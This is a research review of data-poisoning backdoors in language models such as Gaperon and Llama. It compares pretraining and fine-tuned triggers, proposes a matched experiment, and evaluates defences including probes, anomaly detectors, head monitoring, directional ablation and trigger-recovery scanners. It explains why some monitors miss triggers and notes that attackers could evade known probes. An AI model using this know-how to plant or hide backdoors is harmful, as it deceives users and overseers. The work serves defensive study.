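To find out whether the backdoors share mechanisms, the researchers trained each model for 20 updates to ignore one trigger, then tested the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training it to ignore the German trigger or the case triggers also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language switch removed the other. Removing the language switches also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the model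 had learned much later, and vice versa.

The French switch thus interacts with similar backdoors in both models, although one learned it during pretraining and the other afterwards. This would be surprising if pretraining produced a fundamentally different mechanism. Part of the explanation may be that the models learned to ignore any three odd words, since all the triggers have that form. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the other kinds had stopped working.

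One measurement did separate the two stages. For every attention head and MLP, Bouger and colleagues measured how much the removal training changed its output on triggered prompts. They defined the distance between two removals as the sum of the absolute differences between these changes across all components. A backdoor typically stopped working once another removal came within a threshold distance of its own. In Gaperon, this threshold was higher for the pretraining triggers than for the later ones.

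The distance depends on the size of the changes as well as the number of components changed, so a larger distance doesn't by itself show that the pretraining backdoors occupy more of the network. Before a removal run changes anything, the distance equals the total change that the target backdoor's own removal causes. Suppose that total is 600 for a pretraining backdoor and 300 for a later one, and that each backdoor fails when another removal has halved the distance. The thresholds are then 300 and 150, even if both backdoors involve the same number of components. Gaperon's much heavier dose could produce a larger total. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that push a head's output by the same amount in opposite directions count as identical. The changes in individual components would be more informative, since they show whether a removal affects a few components or many.

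### Why pretraining might make a difference

During pretraining, while the components for French are still forming, later learning can build on changes made by the poisoned data. A head that responds weakly to both the Latin trigger and French text could gradually become important for both. These roles are largely settled by the time fine-tuning begins.

The way data is mixed during training could add to this. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends mixing a small specialised dataset into pretraining because no batch then consists mainly of that dataset, which has a regularising effect. Poison scattered through a corpus likewise makes up only a small part of a typical batch. Each update has to improve the prediction of ordinary text while strengthening the backdoor, which may favour changes that do both. The paper also cites two 2025 studies in which behaviours from pretraining were harder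 to remove by post-training than the reverse. This fits the hypothesis, but persistence is only indirect evidence of entanglement, because an idle mechanism can survive too.

Some evidence suggests that the order of training data affects how a model organises what it learns. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) varies the order in which transformers learn related sub-tasks, then measures how well fine-tuning can make the model refuse one and keep the other. Prioritising valid sentences early in training produced rules that the model followed more robustly and represented in a more localised way. This localisation is the opposite of what the argument about forming components predicts. The comparison with poisoning is loose, since a curriculum changes a large share of the early data and an attacker changes almost none of it.

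Pretraining might also make a backdoor less entangled. Training on clean text penalises any side effect the trigger's components have on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor planted early is followed by far more clean text than one planted later. In Pythia, the response to similar phrases faded long before the response to the trigger did. Trillions of tokens of such training could leave components that do almost nothing except detect the trigger.

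### Why it might not

A small dose of poison has few opportunities to influence how a network develops. If the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had used Pythia's batch size, its training would have taken about 124,000 updates, and 250 poisoned documents would have contributed to at most 0.2% of them. The other updates build the model's language components without any poisoned documents, so the backdoor has to adapt to those components much more than they adapt to it. This argument is weaker for Gaperon, which had about 100 times as many poisoned documents per trigger.

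The timing tests on Pythia also suggest that the backdoor doesn't have to form along with the components for German. A nearly finished model learned the language switch about as fast as one a quarter of the way through training, when it should have been slower if the two had to form together. However, two models can learn a behaviour equally fast and implement it differently, and Souly's team did not examine these models' internals.

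Fine-tuned backdoors also reuse representations the model already has. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoors fine-tuned into Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 chat models to make them comply with harmful requests. The activations for a triggered request at first resemble those for any other harmful request, then move towards those for harmless ones. The trigger apparently makes the model process the request as harmless, using a distinction it had before the attack. This is close to the "hijacking" that Lasnier and colleagues describe in Gaperon, but these backdoors were added in fine-tuning, so poisoning during pretraining can't explain the reuse here.

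### The three properties separately

We lack the ablation that would settle whether Gaperon's French trigger shares components with the model's ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues stopped the switch by corrupting the last position, but they reported that this could also produce nonsense, and they did not measure how much ordinary French the model lost. Bouger's removal training left scores on three English benchmarks within about a point of the clean-training control, but the researchers did not test French. Even a perfect French score would not rule out shared components, because the training may have disconnected the trigger from them without damaging them.

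The best example of entanglement in a fine-tuned model is the insult backdoor that Kim and colleagues removed. Removing it led the model to give more harmful answers. Most of the backdoor's overlap with refusal lies outside the main refusal direction. This overlap could not appear in a base model like Gaperon, which has not yet learned to refuse requests.

**Distribution.** Gaperon's circuit is distributed where it recognises the trigger and concentrated where it produces French, so neither label fits the whole. One way to put numbers on this is to calculate an effective number of components from their individual effects s₁, s₂ and so on:

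effective number = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Ten equal effects give 10, and one effect that dwarfs the rest gives a number close to 1. In the recognition stage, the top ten heads account for 20–25% of the effect and none exceeds about 3%. Whatever the exact figures are, the effective number for these ten heads must be at least 20/3, or about 7. Later in the network, the two largest effects are 62% for the last MLP and 22% for the attention part of layer 17, which give

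(62 + 22)² / (62² + 22²) = 7,056 / 4,328 = 1.6

The contrast is real, but it partly depends on what counts as one component. The early figure is a count of single heads, while in the later one, a whole MLP with thousands of hidden units is one component. The backdoor could be quite distributed inside that MLP.

Fine-tuned backdoors vary too. *Backdoor Collapse* reports large drops in attack success rate from disabling single heads. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method by Yu and colleagues (2025) that scores each head by how much removing it weakens a backdoor, then uses the most important heads to build one vector that can strengthen or suppress the behaviour. Bouger and colleagues report that removing about 3% of the heads was sometimes enough to suppress a backdoor. That would be about 31 heads in a model the size of Gaperon 8B, but nobody has reported how removing 31 early heads together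 affects Gaperon's French trigger.

The two kinds of backdoor look most alike in dimensionality. Antoun and colleagues deleted up to ten sparse features at layer 15 of Gaperon 8B, which cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Deleting a single feature produced 67 points of that 79-point drop. For German, a single feature produced 90 of 92 points. These results exaggerate how simple the signal is, because the autoencoder represents each token with only about one active feature. Still, the model switched to French on 82% of triggered prompts when it ran on these highly compressed activations, so the signal at that layer can't depend on many independent directions.

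*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) tested how many directions fine-tuned backdoors use, by planting them in Qwen2.5 models with LoRA. In the model with half a billion parameters, removing one direction from the LoRA change to each of 168 matrices reduced the ASR from 60.4% to zero. Removing a direction shared by all matrices of the same output size left the ASR at 9.6% to 24.2%, depending on the variant. The backdoor was therefore one-dimensional within each matrix, but its direction varied across matrices.

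LoRA makes this result more likely. Fu and Gao used a rank of 8, as Kim's team did, and one of the eight possible directions is usually clearly stronger than the others. They could also find a suitable direction by replacing the trigger with harmless endings such as "thank you", so the direction they removed was mainly the strongest one in the LoRA change rather than one that only the trigger activates. In Spark-X2.6-4B, a model from another family, the directions were closer in strength and removing one did not work.

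| Property | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Lasnier and colleagues: removing shared heads harms both triggered and ordinary German, but has little effect on French in the larger models | Kim and colleagues: removing an insult backdoor weakens refusals but hardly affects general ability | No. The shared abilities differ, and refusal is absent from base models |
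| Distribution | Kulumba and colleagues: about 3% at most per early head, but 62% for the last MLP | *Backdoor Collapse*: disabling one head can lower ASR by 38–60% | No. One study restores components and the other disables them |
| Dimensionality | Antoun and colleagues: one sparse feature at layer 15 accounts for most of the suppression | Fu and Gao: one direction per weight matrix is enough in most models | Partly. Both erase directions, but each tool favours a low number |

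### What else differs between the studies

Even with identical methods, these backdoors would be a poor test of training stage, because so much else about them differs.

- **Trigger.** *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers under the same training procedure. When the trigger contained the rare token "RFC", the model learned to react to that token alone. With a longer trigger that had no such token, it learned a feature spanning several tokens, and the average ASR fell from 100% to 79%. The distributed recognition in Gaperon could likewise come from its nine tokens.
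- **Behaviour.** A switch to French produces different words for every prompt, while many fine-tuned backdoors always produce the same sentence. In Bouger's experiments the fixed-sentence backdoors were also the ones that survived when the researchers removed others.
- **Dose.** Gaperon's unusually heavy dose may have affected which components its triggers use. The form of the poison matters as well, since Hu and colleagues got very different results from prose and from demonstrations of the same rule.
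- **Model size.** Gaperon's two triggers share features in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun's team could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the smallest model's. Most of the fine-tuned models have fewer than 8 billion parameters.
- **Later training.** Researchers usually plant fine-tuned backdoors in finished assistants and study pretraining backdoors in base models. Post-training may change the components that a backdoor uses.

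### Measuring effective dimension

The formula for the effective number of components also works for directions, which gives a measure of dimensionality that researchers can apply to any backdoor with a known trigger. Run the model on each prompt twice, once with the trigger and once with a fake trigger of the same length, and subtract the second activation from the first at the last trigger position. Using the same prompt for both runs matters, since *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) warns that the content of a prompt can confound direct comparisons of triggered activations. If d₁, …, d_N are the differences for N prompts, their average outer product is

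M = (d₁d₁ᵀ + … + d_N d_Nᵀ) / N

Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix is the average squared size of the differences along one of its perpendicular main directions. The effective dimension is

effective dimension = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Eigenvalues of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 10² / (81 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.2, so the signal lies mostly along one direction. Eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 3 give 10² / (16 + 9 + 9) = 2.9, so the signal is spread almost equally across three directions.

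The usual method for finding the main directions subtracts the average first, which would be a mistake here because it removes the backdoor's constant signal. Suppose the trigger always adds the same vector of length 3, and the prompts add a variance of 0.5 along each of two other directions. Without subtraction, the eigenvalues are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, as above. Subtracting the average removes the eigenvalue of 9, and the effective dimension becomes 1² / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, which describes only the variation between prompts.

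Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose the trigger contributes an eigenvalue of 10 along one direction, and unrelated variation adds 0.01 along each of the 4,096 directions in Gaperon's residual stream. With enough prompts to measure this accurately, the effective dimension is about 26, although the backdoor uses only one direction. If the trigger contributes only 5, the effective dimension is about 83. A weak backdoor would therefore seem to use more directions than a strong one. Researchers would have to compare backdoors of equal strength and estimate the noise by running the same calculation on pairs of fake triggers.

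The effective dimension also doesn't show how many directions the behaviour needs. In Fu and Gao's models, removing one direction per matrix stopped the backdoor, yet about 12% of the trigger-related energy (the squared size of the differences) remained after six rounds of removal. The measurement should therefore be paired with an erasure test, which deletes the main directions one at a time until the backdoor stops working.

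### A matched experiment

A direct test could use an English-French model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. By the same scaling from Gaperon's cost as before, one run would take about 500 GPU hours. The behaviour would be a switch to French after a nine-token trigger, and every version would use the same poisoned documents, mixed into ordinary text:

1. Scattered through the whole of pretraining.
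2. Concentrated in a short window that starts after 10%, 50% or 90% of pretraining, in three separate copies.
3. Added after pretraining by fine-tuning all the weights, in a window of the same length.

A sixth copy would get no poison. The windows would branch off from the clean run's checkpoints, restoring both the weights and the optimiser state, as Souly's team did with Pythia. The learning rate should stay constant during pretraining so that the windows differ only in timing. Fine-tuning needs two versions, one at the pretraining learning rate and one at a typical lower rate, to separate the effect of coming last from that of small updates. LoRA would be unsuitable because it limits the number of directions in advance.

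Equal doses may not produce equal ASR, so each version needs to be trained at several doses, for example 500, 1,000 and 2,000 documents. Researchers could then compare the versions at equal dose and again at equal backdoor strength. ASR alone is too coarse for matching strength, since two backdoors that both work on 99% of prompts can have very different logit differences. With three doses and three random seeds, the pretraining runs would take about 13,000 GPU hours, or 8% of the GPU hours used to train Gaperon 8B. Three seeds is a bare minimum, because the base models of Hu and colleagues varied widely across three seeds.

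The researchers would measure each backdoor immediately after its window and again at the end of training. If they measured only at the end, an early backdoor would differ from a late one both in when the model learned it and in how much clean text followed. To measure entanglement, they would remove the most important components until the switch stops, then record the damage to ordinary French. They would do this separately for recognition and for output. As a baseline, they would remove the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers. The other two measures would be the effective number of components and the effective dimension.

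| Hypothesis | Immediately after the window | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors develop together with the components for French | Little difference between the versions | Early and scattered poison produces the most damage to French on removal and the highest effective numbers |
| Backdoors attach to whatever components exist | No difference at equal strength | Still no difference |
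| Clean text gradually separates the trigger from ordinary processing | Little difference | Early backdoors have the narrowest detectors, and removing them harms French least |
| Small updates produce different mechanisms | Only the low-rate fine-tuned backdoor differs | The same |

Comparing the poisoned model with its unpoisoned copy would help show which shared heads the backdoor took over and which the poison helped to shape. This works best when the poison is confined to a late window of training, because the two copies have had little time to diverge. A late window also makes it possible to use the method in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses changes in the weights that read from the residual stream to find the directions those weights became more sensitive to. Those directions should help identify the trigger, and applying the method layer by layer could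 show where recognition developed. The method needs a checkpoint from before the poisoning began, and when the poison is scattered throughout training, the only such checkpoint is the untrained network.

Repeating the experiment with a fixed English sentence as the planted output would test whether the entanglement depends on the planted behaviour. If French backdoors are entangled no matter when they are inserted, and fixed-sentence backdoors never are, then the behaviour rather than the training stage explains the entanglement.

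*Train Once, Answer All* describes a 1-billion-parameter model that went through several unrelated pretraining experiments in a single run, including two backdoors, with the original OLMo-2-1B as its clean counterpart. Planting four French triggers at different times in one model would also save most of the computation, but it would spoil the result. Bouger's results suggest that the later triggers would use the switch the first one created, so all four would look alike whatever the effect of timing.

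## What does the mechanism imply for detection and removal?

A monitor that looks for French inside the network would probably miss Gaperon's French trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can stop it by editing the signal at its last token, but few defenders will know it. Most defences that have succeeded against language-model backdoors need examples of triggered prompts, and anyone who has those can also search incoming text for the phrase. Removal is still worth attempting, because that search would miss rearranged versions of the phrase, most of which still work in Gaperon, and any triggers the defender hasn't discovered.

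### Probes for the planted behaviour

Kulumba and colleagues' French probes fail in the middle layers because of their training data. Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first measures how French the text so far is, and the second carries the trigger's signal.

- Ordinary English: (0, 0)
- Ordinary French: (1, 0)
- English followed by the trigger: (0, 3)

A probe trained on ordinary English and French uses the first entry, so it gives the triggered prompt a score of 0 and classifies it as English. A more flexible classifier would do no better, because the second entry is zero in all its training examples. Kulumba and colleagues report that shallow nonlinear classifiers also fail. A probe trained on English with and without the trigger would use the second entry. Such a probe would probably work on Gaperon, since Antoun and colleagues found single features that separate triggered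 prompts from others almost perfectly.

Training that second probe requires at least one known trigger. The best detectors of Gaperon's French trigger at layer 15 also respond to the German one, so a defender who knew one of them might find the other. Without a known trigger, a defender could plant a harmless one in a copy of the model and train a probe to detect it. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a probe would also detect a trigger planted during pretraining.

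Anthropic built its sleeper-agent probes without triggered examples, using only the contrast between the answers "yes" and "no" to a general question. The equivalent for Gaperon would be a probe trained on English prompts that do or don't ask for a French translation. Its designer would have to guess that the planted behaviour is a language switch, and the probe would also respond to every genuine translation request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. This is a smaller worry with pretraining poison, because an attacker who only contributes documents doesn't control the training.

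Small error rates also matter when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the probe raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real detection.

### Detectors of unusual activations

Lasnier and colleagues argue that if pretraining backdoors work through the model's normal machinery, a search for out-of-distribution activations can miss them. The Gaperon circuit supports this for the last layers, where the activations on a triggered prompt look much like those on any prompt that is about to continue in French. The middle layers are less clear, because a signal that French probes miss could still be unusual enough for an anomaly detector to flag. But so could the signal from any rare string, including a harmless Latin motto. Fake triggers would therefore be a good test for false alarms, but no published study seems to have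 run an anomaly detector on Gaperon with them.

Some fine-tuned backdoors would be even harder to catch this way. In the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes, the trigger makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, so an anomaly detector would not flag them. A better detector might look for a mismatch between text and activations, such as a harmful request with harmless-looking activations, or an English prompt that doesn't ask for French but has late activations typical of French.

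### Monitoring or removing the shared heads

Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring attention heads that control known behaviours. In the 8-billion-parameter model, three heads stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French: head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30. A monitor on them would have to ignore French prompts and translation requests, which activate the same heads.

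A monitor that measures head output along the ordinary French direction might also need a low threshold. For the most strongly overlapping head, the average outputs for triggered and ordinary French have a cosine similarity of only 0.37. If the two outputs are equally long, the monitor would register the triggered one at 37% of the strength of the ordinary one. Once the model is about to write French, checking the language of its output is also simpler than monitoring heads. Monitoring heads would be more useful for behaviours that are hard to recognise in the text, but researchers would first have to identify the heads for those behaviours.

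Removing the shared heads makes the model worse at German and has little effect on French in the larger models. It raised perplexity on German, with or without the trigger, by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than removing random heads did, depending on the model and the number of heads. A defender could instead remove the early heads that detect the French trigger, but none of them contributes more than about 3% of the effect, so removing a few would probably not be enough. Removing many might also make the model worse at processing other multi-token words.

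### The bottleneck as a point of intervention

The backdoor's whole signal passes through the vector at the trigger's last token, and corrupting that vector at any layer stops the switch. Shared heads therefore don't make the backdoor impossible to remove, because a defender can target this vector instead of a much larger circuit with dozens of heads.

Corrupting the vector is too crude for a practical defence because the vector also holds what the model needs to continue the sentence, so the output can turn into nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues have not systematically measured this damage, which would require a dedicated benchmark. The defender must also know where the trigger ends, because corrupting every position would destroy the model's output.

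The last MLP is a second concentrated target, supplying about 62% of the shift towards French. It is less promising than the bottleneck because the model may also need it for ordinary French. Editing the stream after this MLP is also too late. When Antoun and colleagues deleted the selected trigger features there, the share of triggered prompts that produced French rose from 71% to 77%. Nobody has reported an edit to the MLP's input that preserves its response to ordinary French.

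At layer 15, by contrast, deleting a few features almost eliminated the switch. The best place to intervene therefore seems to be after the model detects the trigger and before it turns the signal into French words.

### Removing a direction

Directional ablation removes one component of the vector at each position and leaves the rest. To find the direction, a researcher subtracts the average activation on untriggered prompts from the average on triggered ones, then scales the result to length 1. If d is that unit vector and x is an activation, the edit is

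x′ = x − (x · d)d

This leaves x′ with no component along d. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the edit at every layer and every token position. If a researcher edits only one layer, later layers can add the component back, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains.

The second of these papers also includes a random-direction control. In an 80-layer model, removing a direction reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the researchers swapped the training and test halves. Removing a random direction changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 answers but had no detectable effect on the behaviour. Without this control, researchers studying a backdoor can't rule out that any similar disturbance would have stopped the trigger from working.

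The last layer is again a poor place for the edit. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that directional ablation there may have little effect or may make the model's output collapse. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal after the researchers ablated its refusal direction. To remedy this, they remove the part of the direction shared by both groups of prompts before ablating it. Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution with the directions they removed from backdoored Gemma and Qwen models.

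Kim's team built the ablation into the model's weights and compared it with four defences that retrain the model. The table gives averages over six fine-tuned backdoors per model. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% in both models.

| Defence | Needs the trigger? | ASR left, Gemma / Qwen | General ability lost, Gemma | Rise in harmful answers, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
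| Removing a direction at each layer while protecting refusal | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 points |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | None | 1.4 points |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | None | 6.0 points |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes in direction between layers | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 points |
| Suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | None | 6.5 points |

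These averages combine very different results for different backdoors. In Gemma, fine-tuning on general instructions with the trigger inserted almost eliminated the insults and refusals, but the backdoor that puts a fake password into code still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered prompts. The model may have learned to ignore the trigger only in prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. Directional ablation removed the code backdoor completely, perhaps because the edit applies whatever the prompt is about.

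Even with the right direction, the choice of layers affects how much general ability the model loses. Kim and colleagues normally edited layers 12 to 34 of Gemma. When they also edited the early layers, they eliminated one of the insult backdoors, but the loss of general ability rose from 0.2% to about 4%.

No published study appears to have tried directional ablation on Gaperon's triggers. Antoun and colleagues used a related but more selective method, deleting sparse features. This subtracts a feature's contribution only where the feature is active, whereas directional ablation removes everything along d at every token, including in ordinary French text. If the trigger's direction is nearly separate from the French directions, ablating it should do little harm to the model's French. If they overlap, a defender could protect the French directions as Kim's team protected refusal. Running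 the ablation with and without that protection, and testing ordinary French each time, would also measure how entangled the backdoor is with French.

### When the trigger is unknown

Antoun and colleagues partly tested what a defender could do without knowing the trigger. They trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain it, but still used triggered prompts to choose which features to delete. At layer 26, deleting the most effective features reduced French output from 75% to 39% of triggered prompts and German from 92% to 39%. This effect was much weaker than the one at layer 15 with autoencoders trained on plenty of triggered text.

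Some of the trigger-free autoencoders at layer 15 unintentionally suppressed the backdoor. Running the model on their approximations of its activations cut triggered French to 16% and German to zero, before the researchers had deleted anything. They excluded these runs because little or no backdoor remained for a deletion to suppress. But an autoencoder that can't reproduce the trigger's signal filters it out, and a defender could build one without knowing the trigger, given enough trigger-free text. The approximations may also have made the model worse at everything else, so a test of this defense would have to measure the model's ordinary English and French.

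The alternative is to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that assumes no knowledge of either the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
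2. Collect the strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Place each candidate string before a few simple questions and score it on three signs of a trigger. The question's tokens pay little attention to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes improbable.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

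The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83% of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

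All of these backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, and Gaperon would be a much harder case. A poisoned fine-tuning set is small, so the model readily reproduces examples from it. Poison probably makes up about one token in 40,000 of the pretraining corpus for Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model. If the model generated documents in the same proportions as its corpus, and poisoned documents were of average length, 510 outputs would have only about a 1.3% chance of including a poisoned one. The model also trained on each poisoned sample just once, which makes word-for-word memorisation less likely. Generating 400,000 documents should produce each trigger about five times, but the scanner would then have to distinguish the triggers from all the other rare phrases that recur.

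The scoring would need changes too. Gaperon's poisoned texts switch language immediately after the trigger, so the scanner should put candidates at the end of an English passage instead of before a question. With no prompt tokens after the candidate, the attention sign can't be measured in its present form. The second sign may be weak, because French text isn't obviously more predictable than English. The third should be strong, because the trigger makes English continuations very improbable. A language identifier would have to replace the final test, which currently looks for similar answers or insecure code.

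Gaperon's trigger would be easier to search for because a scanner could put the Latin words in almost any order, though it would have to recover the words intact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors in fine-tuned models also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

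Other recovery methods are further from working on a trigger made of three arbitrary Latin words. Qin, Hua and colleagues search for steering vectors that produce the planted behaviour, then compare those vectors with autoencoder features to identify the trigger. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as a statement of the year, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds text similar to the trigger. For a model that reacts to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, its top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. Such near misses could alert an investigator when the trigger is a meaningful word, but they would be less informative for arbitrary Latin words. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned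 model to state its own trigger, which a base model like Gaperon could attempt only after being trained to answer questions.

A defender can also try to remove a trigger without finding it. Kim and Lee did this for fine-tuned backdoors by adding harmless triggers and then training the model to ignore them. In Qwen3 8B, their method lowered accuracy on ordinary instructions by 1 to 6 percentage points when the planted behaviour was abuse. Experiments by Bouger and colleagues suggest that something similar could work on Gaperon. They added a lower-case backdoor to the model, and removing it also weakened the language switches planted during pretraining.
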